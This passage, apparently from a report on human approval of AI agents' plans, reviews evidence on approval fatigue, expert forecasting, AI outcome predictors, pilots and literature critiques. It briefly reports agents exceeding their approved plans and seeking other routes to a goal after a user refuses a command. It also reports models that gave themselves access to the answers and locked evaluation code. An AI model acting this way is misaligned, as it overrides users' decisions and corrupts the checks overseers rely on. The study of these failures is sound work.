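The catch rate also depends on how often the system asks. If fatigue explains even part of the fall from 17% to 5%, every trivial prompt makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next dangerous command, so asking less often would raise the catch rate as well as save time. Schulman proposes raising it by spending more time on each decision. If a 15-minute lesson and quiz let a person catch 60% of bad decisions, and one decision in twenty is bad, the lesson and quiz are worth the time once the possible loss exceeds $500.

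Reversibility matters as much as the size of the damage, because $L$ includes only damage that nobody can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by both. Fixed rules block the worst actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person reviews only the rest. An edit to a file whose earlier versions are saved can go ahead without a prompt, while deleting shared data, publishing private code or sending money should wait for a person's approval. *The End of Code Review* (2026) would likewise reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of software design and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

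A person's time is also well spent on questions that only they can answer. An automated check can detect a destructive command, but it can't detect a constraint that a colleague never wrote down or determine whether "clean up" was meant to include the shared files. Such questions mostly come up in the plan, when they are easy to settle because the agent hasn't written anything yet.

Agents can also depart from an approved plan. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked but stayed inside the folders they had permission to use, so no permission prompt would have stopped them. Before dropping a promised step, widening the task or adopting a revised plan, an agent should ask for approval again and show only what has changed, so that the approver can judge it quickly. A refusal needs to cover the goal as well as the particular command, because agents are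 designed to look for another way to reach the goal when a user refuses a command.

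## How well experts forecast the results of plans

Anyone who approves a plan is implicitly forecasting that it will work. Few studies have followed AI-written plans to their outcomes, but researchers in several fields have compared people's judgments of each other's proposals with the results. These proposals range from a sentence in an email to a railway line. Experts usually expected too much of them, though in some fields they could tell the better proposals from the worse ones.

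### Fifteen ways to make people press keys

The most favourable evidence comes from *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), which used a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed "a" and "b" in turn for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed only in a paragraph about incentives, such as a payment per 100 points, a delayed payment or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics the results for three versions and asked them to forecast the average score for the other 15.

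The academics' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics who were more senior, more cited or more experienced with the topic were no more accurate than the others. Students and online workers were worse than the academics at forecasting the scores but just as good at ranking the incentives. One person's ranking typically correlated with the true ranking at about 0.4, and a group's average at about 0.8.

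These two figures give a rough idea of how many approvers are worth asking. Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person but keeps the errors that everyone shares. If an individual reaches 0.4 and a large group 0.8, two people's rankings should correlate with each other at about (0.4/0.8)² = 0.25. The average of $k$ people's rankings should then correlate with the results at

$$r_k = 0.8\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,k}{1 + 0.25\,(k-1)}},$$

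which is 0.57 for three people, 0.63 for five and 0.70 for ten. So the first few extra opinions help most. They help only if the group as a whole knows something useful, however. In the Stanford study of research ideas, scores averaged over several reviewers still had almost no correlation with the scores after execution.

A person's record was a better guide to accuracy than their credentials. People who forecast the effect of one incentive well tended to forecast the others well too, and the fifth of undergraduates and PhD students who looked best on signs such as this beat the academics by 15%. Confidence is a less reliable sign. It went with somewhat better forecasts in this experiment, mainly among non-experts, but with worse ones in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters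 in that study overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Expertise in a project's field again made no difference to accuracy.

### When a forecast of zero beats the experts

Experts' forecasts can correlate highly with results and still be no more accurate than a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) tested this by reanalysing five forecasting studies with 640 professionals in total. For one of these, the key-pressing experiment, Bowen's rule drew straight lines between the three results the academics had seen, so a payment of 4 cents would get a score a third of the way from the 1-cent result to the 10-cent result. The rule used no psychology, yet individual academics did no better. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the score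 by 71 points, but it fell by only 25. Bowen scored individuals, so the academics' average forecast may still have beaten the rule.

Three of the other studies were about attempts to change people's behaviour, and for these Bowen used the even simpler rule of forecasting no effect. The table below compares the errors. The fifth column, calculated from Bowen's figures, gives the smallest error the experts' average forecast could have had. This is the square of their shared bias, which averaging cannot remove.

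| Trials | Average forecast | Average result | Squared error, one expert | Squared error, experts' average (at least) | Squared error, forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 programmes to get gym members to exercise | 2.5 extra visits a week | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 22 text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 more people per 100 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 5.8 | 4.80 |
| 126 trials by two US "nudge units" | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 | 54.59 | 11.4 | 7.48 |

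In the gym trial, even the best way of averaging the experts' opinions would have done far worse than a forecast of zero. The other two margins could be due to chance. Experience helped a little at most. People who had run more than five trials of this kind still overestimated the nudge units' effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for people who had run none, and this difference could also be due to chance.

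*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* describes a trial in which 30 scientists designed programmes to increase gym visits among 61,293 members of a fitness chain. Of these programmes, 45% increased visits, and the best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, but Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022) quotes the finding of "no robust correlations" between forecasts and effects, along with the researchers' own estimate that the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic. Forecasts that were all too high by the same amount could still have helped someone choose between programmes, but these also got the ranking wrong.

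Ranking was probably harder here than in the key-pressing task because the gym programmes' effects were small and close together. The forecasters also had no results from similar programmes to show them how large the effects might be. Someone approving plans is in the same position when an agent offers several competent plans for a new kind of task.

People who knew the setting were also too optimistic. According to the news site The 74, the effect in a later trial of emails to teachers was at least 30 times smaller than forecast by the scientists who had designed the emails, the staff of the maths platform that sent them and a sample of teachers. Belief in their own work could explain the designers' optimism, but not the teachers'.

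People may also stick to a forecast after seeing evidence against it. The forecasters in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* were too optimistic about a programme that had no effect, and information about a pilot did not change their minds. Self-described experts were especially resistant to news that it did not work. An approver who asks for a pilot should therefore write down in advance which result would make them reject the plan.

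Effects on people's stated views seem easier to forecast than effects on their behaviour. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* asked academics and members of the public to forecast how different messages would affect Americans' beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to do a task that got trees planted. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group forecast the effects on behaviour accurately.

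### Betting on replications

A replication repeats a published experiment to check its result, so forecasters know both the design and the earlier result. In one of the studies that Bowen reanalysed, psychologists gave published findings an average 54% chance of replicating, and about 32% did. Bowen scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The psychologists averaged 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

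Dreber and colleagues, who had collected those forecasts, also ran a prediction market. Psychologists traded shares that paid out if a study replicated, so a share's price served as the group's estimate of the probability of replication. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015) reports that the market was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the studies, compared with 58% for the survey. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled 103 replications from four such projects and found that the markets were right 73% of the time, with a correlation of 0.58 between price and outcome.

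Prediction markets forecast replications far better than reviewers forecast the results of new research ideas. Replications are easier to forecast because the original paper contains clues, such as a small sample or a barely significant p-value. A market also lets people who know more bet more. Few plans are important enough to justify running a market, but an approver can get the main advantage of a replication forecast by asking how the most similar earlier attempt turned out.

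### Developers who expected AI to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that tested software developers' forecasts about their own work. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for it.

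The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased that time by 19% (95% interval from 2% to 39%). Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%, although they had read a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accurate forecasts.

Yet the same developers were good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. They had years of practice at estimating task times in their own projects, but much less at estimating how much AI would change them.

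After the study, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They had done each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, after an agent carries out a plan meant to save time or improve quality, the approver will still not know whether the plan did so.

The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of AI tools. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for ten developers from the first study (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said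 they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

The forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in early 2025, but it lies well inside the later interval for the returning developers. So experts' forecasts about a tool can become roughly right because the tool has improved, even if the experts are no better at forecasting.

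METR's other results from 2026 don't settle how well people now judge the gain from AI. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they had the earlier study in mind. If so, seeing a mistake documented made them more cautious, which their everyday experience had not done.

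METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model further, to avoid the problem of missing tasks. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

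### What grant panels can see

Grant panels score research proposals to decide which ones to fund. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) is the largest test of how well those scores predict results. It covers more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The association remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution, so the panels seem to have found useful information in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't provide.

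Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and found the scores less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now funds few applications with worse scores. Within that range, the scores hardly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones.

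The two findings are compatible. A 15% change in citations is easy to detect with 130,000 grants, but it is small compared with the differences between individual grants, some of which produce many times more citations than others. If the logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is only a guess, the change corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Removing the grants with poorer scores narrows the range of scores, which weakens the correlation further. Li and Agha's result therefore supports using panels to raise the average quality of a large programme, while Fang and colleagues' result is the better guide for choosing between two strong proposals.

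Neither study covers rejected applications, so panels might be much better at rejecting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of outcomes, since researchers may cite a paper because it comes from a well-known group.

The text of a plan may influence review panels less than applicants assume. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half the panel members, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal made no detectable difference to how they ranked the applicants, which suggests that panels asked to judge a plan are partly judging the person who wrote it. The experiment did not follow the projects, so it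 can't show whether relying on CVs led to worse choices.

When the same AI agent writes several plans, an approver cannot choose between them by comparing their authors' CVs. The closest equivalent is the agent's record on similar tasks, which helps the approver judge how far to trust the agent in general but not which plan is best.

### Product changes that failed to help

Software companies can test a change by showing the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the rest. Large companies run thousands of these experiments a year, and each shows within weeks whether the change helped. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and a third made things worse. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*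 (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists lower success rates for products already tuned for years: about 15% at Bing, 10% at Netflix and 8% for Airbnb's search.

Someone had thought each of these changes good enough to build, so the figures are success rates among approved plans. The companies seldom built the ideas they turned down. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes one exception, an idea for displaying advertising headlines on Bing that sat on a list for more than six months because managers gave it a low priority. When an engineer tried it, it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

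Success rates probably stay low after so many tests because teams use up the easy improvements first, so their proposals become harder to judge as they gain experience. A less likely explanation is that quick feedback does not improve judgment. Either way, the companies succeed mainly by testing many ideas and keeping the few that work.

The formula for the success rate among approved plans, with a positive test result counted as approval, shows how much stronger a test is than an opinion. Under the usual settings, an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the changes that help and 2.5% of those that make no difference, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a change helps by 0.8/0.025 = 32. If one idea in ten is good, a positive result raises the chance that the idea helps from 10% to 78%. Approval from the lenient overseer in the earlier example would raise it only to 11%.

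### Railways, bridges and the record of similar projects

Governments can't run randomized trials of railways, so they have to rely on forecasts. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reported that 8.5% of the large projects in a database of more than 16,000 met both budget and schedule.

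If the errors were honest and random, about as many projects would come in under budget as over it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that promoters kept their estimates low to get projects approved. But optimism would also make overruns more common than underruns, and the cost figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Governments also add to projects after approving them, which raises the cost even if the original estimate was honest. Whatever their cause, overruns matter to the person deciding whether to build.

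Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, builds on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster sets aside the details of the project, collects similar projects that are finished and works out how far each exceeded its estimate. The forecaster then adds an allowance to the project's estimate, based on how much risk the approver will accept. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped to write for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004 recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to reduce the chance of an overrun to one in five.

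The method corrects the size of forecasts but not their ranking, because every railway gets the same allowance. The choice of class is open to dispute, since a promoter can always argue that this project is different. Builders who know about a generous allowance may also spend it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI-written plans

Experts did best when they ranked options that differed a lot, knew some results from similar cases and combined several opinions. Most approvers of AI-written plans have none of these advantages. They decide alone whether a single plan is good enough, and people made this kind of absolute judgment badly in the gym and nudge trials. Approvers could ask the agent for several plans and rank them, but in the study of maths and trivia questions, people barely beat chance at choosing between two plans. Ranking should help more when the plans take very different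 approaches.

Approvers can get quick feedback on many software plans but almost no research proposals. Even with software, an approver has to write down a forecast first and then compare it with a measured result to learn from the feedback. The developers in METR's study finished dozens of tasks without noticing that AI had slowed them down. Feedback on an AI agent also goes out of date. A railway built 20 years ago is still a fair comparison for a new one, but a company may replace the model behind an agent within months, and the approver then has to reassess what the agent can do.

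The agent that proposes a plan also describes its merits, much as a railway's promoter does, although the agent has no career that depends on approval. Even so, the approver reads a fluent, orderly case for the plan and seldom an equally fluent case against it. Asking someone else to review the plan would not be enough to remove the optimism, because the outside judges of the gym programmes had no stake in them and still expected far too much.

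Approvers do have one advantage over transport ministers, which is that an agent can produce a reference class in weeks. Suppose 60 of an agent's last 100 plans succeeded, including 6 of the 8 that moved data from one database to another. Eight cases are too few to rely on alone. One way to combine the two records is to add ten imaginary database plans that succeeded at the overall rate of 60%, which gives

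$$\frac{6 + 6}{8 + 10} = 67\%.$$

Ten is a judgment call, and the number should be larger if the agent's success rate varies little across kinds of task. The approver can then adjust the 67% based on the new plan, but only as much as their own track record justifies. For the lenient overseer, approval raises it only to 69%.

Reviewers can use the same log to correct an agent's forecasts. If the agent forecast an average gain of 30% for its last ten plans to speed up a program, and the actual average was 10%, reviewers should treat a new forecast of 30% as about 10% unless something specific about the plan suggests otherwise. This works only if someone measured the program's speed before and after each change.

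A plan unlike any in the log has no reference class, and experts also forecast such plans least accurately. If the agent can test the plan on a copy of the data or on a small share of users, the approver should ask for that test before seeking more opinions.

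## Tools that help an approver predict

An approver who is unsure of their judgment of a plan can ask an AI system to forecast the result, try the plan on a small scale, or search for earlier work that tested something similar. Nearly all the evidence on these aids comes from machine-learning research, where a computer can often score an idea within hours and thousands of papers record which methods did better.

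### Training a model to pick the better idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The ideas might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. An idea counted as better if it outperformed the other on more benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score.

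Wen and colleagues took the ideas from conference papers. A language model extracted the methods each paper compared and their scores, and summarized each method without its results. They paired only methods from the same paper, because different papers may use different data or settings, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 test pairs. At least one idea in each pair came out after June 2024, when the training data ended for the model they used, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

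The finished predictor first searches for older papers on similar ideas or their components, summarizes them and discards the irrelevant ones. Searching helped only when the summaries covered full papers. On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any search, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs then predicts the winner. Fine-tuning helped most, raising accuracy on the full test set from about 52% to 77%, but it worked only when the training data contained just the answers. Training the model on its own written reasoning left accuracy at 48%.

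Wen and colleagues underrate the untuned models of the time by describing them as no better than random guessing. The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% under this rule. A model that scored 52% might have given inconsistent answers on a quarter of the pairs and been right on 69% of the rest.

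### How the predictor compared with experts

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 difficult pairs, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes on it. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the predictor was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference of seven pairs could be due to chance, since the predictor's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%. However, the scoring rule favoured the humans, because they answered only once and so could not contradict themselves.

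Picking the best expert on each topic afterwards raised the human score to 60.0%, but this isn't evidence that some experts were better at predicting. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best score would average 69%.

The experts' agreement was also weak. On average, 75% of individual answers matched the majority's, but five people guessing at random would average 69%. What agreement there was did not help the experts pick winners. They may have shared a preference for mathematical complexity, because they often chose the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost, while the predictor did not. Wen and colleagues selected those pairs because complexity was misleading in them, so the comparison doesn't show how often complexity is a good sign.

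The use of published papers is a larger concern. Authors usually publish methods that beat older ones, so a predictor could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their predictor was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to pick them. They also tested 289 other possible cues, such as how specialized an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81% when a cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser, so the predictor probably relied on some of them. But these checks cannot cover failed ideas that nobody published, and approvers see many such ideas.

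The test closest to an approver's problem used 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford execution study. The predictor judged whether each idea would beat the existing method and was right on 21 (63.6%, with an interval from about 47% to 80%). If two-thirds of the ideas had failed, always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate.

An earlier benchmark, BrainBench, suggested in 2024 that language models could predict neuroscience results better than experts. Models and experts had to choose between a study's real abstract and a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than their own task, because even a small fine-tuned model scores over 80% on it. Researchers also know the result when they write an abstract's background, whereas someone writing a plan does not.

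Mule and colleagues showed that a predictor can be small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Training raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61% without this training. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the small model's accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. An approver should therefore check what kinds of plans a predictor was trained on.

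Some versions of the small model also gave reasons for their choices. The version that did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs (67%) often gave superficial reasons, such as an idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A predictor can therefore be more accurate than an expert and still give reasons that an approver should not repeat.

### What current models can forecast without training

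The latest general models make useful forecasts without fine-tuning, at least for small experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as recognizing dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Half the changes were supposed to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the code and the proposed change and forecast the new score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 76%, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, for 69%.

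Opus 5.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.70. By the earlier formula, using forecasts that accurate to choose the best of ten plans would give a result almost 1.1 standard deviations above average. The correlation was as high as 0.97 on one task but only 0.62 on the dog breeds task, where Opus 5.5 forecast that one change would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations and it instead raised the score by 1.0.

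Every plan in a real queue is meant to help, so predicting the direction of its effect correctly is less impressive there. Of the changes Claude Fable 5.1 proposed as improvements, 88% worked. Someone who approved them all without reading them would have been right more often than Opus 5.5 was across the whole set. A forecast would have been much more useful for Kimi K3's proposals, of which only 52% worked.

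When Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 10 points, the actual gain was about 8 on average, so approvers should shrink its forecasts rather than enlarge them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because a line predicting Opus 5.5's forecasts from the actual changes has a slope of only 0.61. But an approver has the forecast and wants to know the result, which requires a line predicting actual changes from forecasts. Its slope is the squared correlation divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80.

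The models did not favour their own ideas. Relative to the other models' forecasts, each was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own proposals, which is indistinguishable from zero. An approver can reasonably ask the agent that wrote a plan to forecast the result, although the agent may overlook the same problem when forecasting as it did when planning.

Forecasts are much worse in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted the outcomes of recent experiments 14% to 26% of the time, about the same as human experts (20%). The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

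Past results from similar experiments greatly improve forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Letting a model read records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average rank correlation between its forecasts and the results from 0.51 to 0.77. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Giving a model more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

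The log that an approver keeps to check their own accuracy can therefore also improve an AI system's forecasts. In one setting, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62, so the log need not be long. Records from other settings helped less and can mislead. For example, a simple statistical method predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change made things worse because this program already used an improved algorithm of the same family. The language model had forecast the loss almost exactly, even without records.

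### Trying out hundreds of ideas

A small trial can replace a forecast when an agent can write and run the code itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes ideas in plain language and returns their scores. For each idea, a language model writes ten versions of the code changes, revises any that do not fit the existing program, and keeps the first that does. The system then finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and records the result.

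The researchers used it to look for ways to train a small language model faster and to improve a method for teaching a model mathematics. In each of ten rounds, an AI model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, some new and others combining earlier successes. The best idea for the mathematics problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution by students in a Stanford course (68.8%). The best training recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts had cut it to 2.1.

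Most of the gain came from testing many ideas and keeping the few that worked, as software companies do with product changes. The average mathematics idea scored about 44% to 46%, which is worse than changing nothing. Reading the ideas would have been a poor way to find the good ones. A proposal to give more weight to the words in a question that had contributed most to a correct answer scored 45.2%, while a proposal to keep a running store of mathematical facts during each problem scored 58.0%.

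A crashed trial is weak evidence about the idea being tested. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mathematics ideas, 84% ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. Who wrote the code seems to matter much less once an idea runs. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of them. An approver should therefore treat a crash as a missing result and ask for another attempt, but count a low score as evidence against the idea.

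The agent also has to be unable to tamper with the score. During development, Si and colleagues found that models had several times changed the program to give it access to the text it was supposed to predict, and then locked the evaluation code. They also warn that an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, which no small trial can rule out.

### How much a short pilot adds

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, compared forecasts with pilot experiments. They collected 1,000 pairs of programs that research agents had written for the same task, and asked models which program in each pair had led to the better final result. In some tests, the model only read the plans and code. In others, an agent first ran shortened experiments on a GPU, and a model then chose a program based on the agent's findings.

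| How the model chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| One of three leading models, reading only | 65–67% |
| A model that weighed all three models' reasoning | 69% |
| Pilot of up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot of up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot of up to 4 hours | 84% |

Two extra opinions therefore helped less than five minutes of testing, and extending the testing from 30 minutes to four hours added almost nothing. The pairs did not include near-ties, so all the percentages would be lower for plans of similar quality.

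The agents had to simplify the experiments to finish in time. Pilots on part of the data were less reliable than pilots on all of it. The agents chose much worse when they removed the schedule that adjusts the speed of learning or the step that adds varied copies of the training examples, because the programs often depended on these features. Most other cuts, such as fewer passes over the data, were associated with better choices. An approver should therefore prefer a shorter run of the real plan to a full run of a simplified one.

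In practice, pilots are also worth the time they take, though by a smaller margin. Foster and colleagues gave a research agent 24 hours per task and counted pilot time against the limit. Its average score was 0.684 when it picked programs at random, 0.711 with forecasts and 0.729 with pilots. It would have scored 0.748 if it could have run every candidate without using any of that time. Both aids beat random picking by just enough to rule out chance, but the advantage of pilots over forecasts is less certain. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in an agent that forecasts first and then tests the promising candidates. The agent reached its results six times faster than by running everything, although its forecasts were right only 61.5% of the time.

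Someone still has to decide whether a pilot's result is real or due to chance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and human experts direct the same coding agent through a series of experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time, and cost $282 per run compared with the expert's $9,123. But the strongest experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely did this. An approver can ask the agent to make the same check by running the unchanged version several times alongside the pilot.

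### Critiques based on earlier research

When a pilot is impossible, as it often is in biology or ecology, an AI system can search the literature for evidence about a plan. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a proposal into its methods and finds papers that used similar ones. It reads those papers' methods and results, then lists the evidence for and against each proposed method and suggests changes. A separate part compares the proposal with earlier work to see what is new. One evaluation takes about 12 minutes and costs up to $3.

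This evidence would have helped the reviewers who praised ideas without asking whether the method was likely to work. ScholarEval's references are also real. All of its links worked, while at least 14% of the links from ordinary language models without search were broken. In a blind comparison, 18 researchers tried ScholarEval or OpenAI's Deep Research, a general search agent, on their own ideas. They found ScholarEval more useful and said they would cite more of its references (2.7 against 1.1 per evaluation).

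But Moussa and colleagues did not test whether the critiques predict results. They measured how well the tool covered 1,076 points that human reviewers had made about 117 research ideas. Its coverage averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 for the best alternative. Agreement with reviewers is weak evidence that a tool can predict results, because reviewers' scores predicted outcomes poorly in the Stanford study. The measure also counts only the reviewers' points that a critique covers, so mistaken objections do not lower a tool's score.

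Mistaken objections matter because a critic that finds fault with every plan may just make the approver stricter, so that the approver rejects more good plans as well as more bad ones. To find out whether critiques help, researchers would have to show them to approvers for a random half of a set of good and bad plans, then compare how often approvers accept each kind with and without critiques. The same test would work for debate, in which one AI system argues for a plan and another argues against it.

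Until an approver has such results, the safest way to use a critique is as a list of things to check. The approver can verify a claim like "A 2023 paper tried this and it failed" in minutes by opening the paper, but a remark like "The approach may not scale" applies to almost any plan and should not change the decision.

### Reading, forecasting or running a pilot

Suppose an approver has 100 research proposals, 30 of which would succeed. Carrying one out takes 100 hours, roughly as in the Stanford study, and a success saves 300 hours of later work. With $b$, $h$ and $f$ as before, $V$ for the value of a success, $C$ for the cost of carrying out a plan and $k$ for the cost of checking it, the average gain per proposal is

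$$b\,h\,V - \big(b\,h + (1-b)\,f\big)\,C - k.$$

The reader in the table is the lenient overseer from the first example, who spends half an hour on each proposal. The predictor takes 15 minutes to use and correctly classifies 65% of good plans and 65% of bad ones, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found for unpublished ideas. The pilot takes five hours and correctly classifies 80% of each, in line with Foster and colleagues' results.

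| Method | Good plans approved (of 30) | Bad plans approved (of 70) | Net gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 30 | 70 | −1,000 |
| Read and decide | 27 | 56 | −250 |
| Ask the predictor | 19.5 | 24.5 | 1,425 |
| Run a pilot of every plan | 24 | 14 | 2,900 |
| Ask the predictor, then pilot the plans it favours | 15.6 | 4.9 | 2,385 |

Approving every plan on sight loses time overall because most of the plans fail. Screening the plans with even a mediocre predictor saves time overall, and testing each plan in a pilot instead saves twice as much. Using both gives the highest success rate among approved plans (76%), but it saves less time than the pilot alone because the predictor rejects a third of the good plans before the pilot.

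With these numbers, piloting every plan is best if a pilot takes less than about 14 hours. Between 14 and 27 hours, it is better to run the predictor first and pilot only the plans it selects. Above 27 hours, using the predictor alone is best. The calculation assumes that the predictor's errors are independent of the pilot's. If both tend to be wrong about the same plans, using them together stops fewer bad plans than the table shows but also loses fewer good ones.

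With a better agent, piloting every plan can gain less than approving every plan. If 88 of the 100 plans would succeed, approving them all gains 16,400 hours, while piloting them all gains only 13,340, because the approver rejects about 18 good plans along with 10 bad ones. The approver could fix this by rejecting only the plans that do very badly in the pilot.

These figures assume that a failed plan only wastes time. If each bad plan also caused damage that took 2,000 hours to repair, approving every plan from the same good agent would lose 7,600 hours. Piloting them all would still gain 8,540 hours, provided the pilots ran in a sandbox where they couldn't cause that damage.

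## Training AI to take actions an overseer approves of

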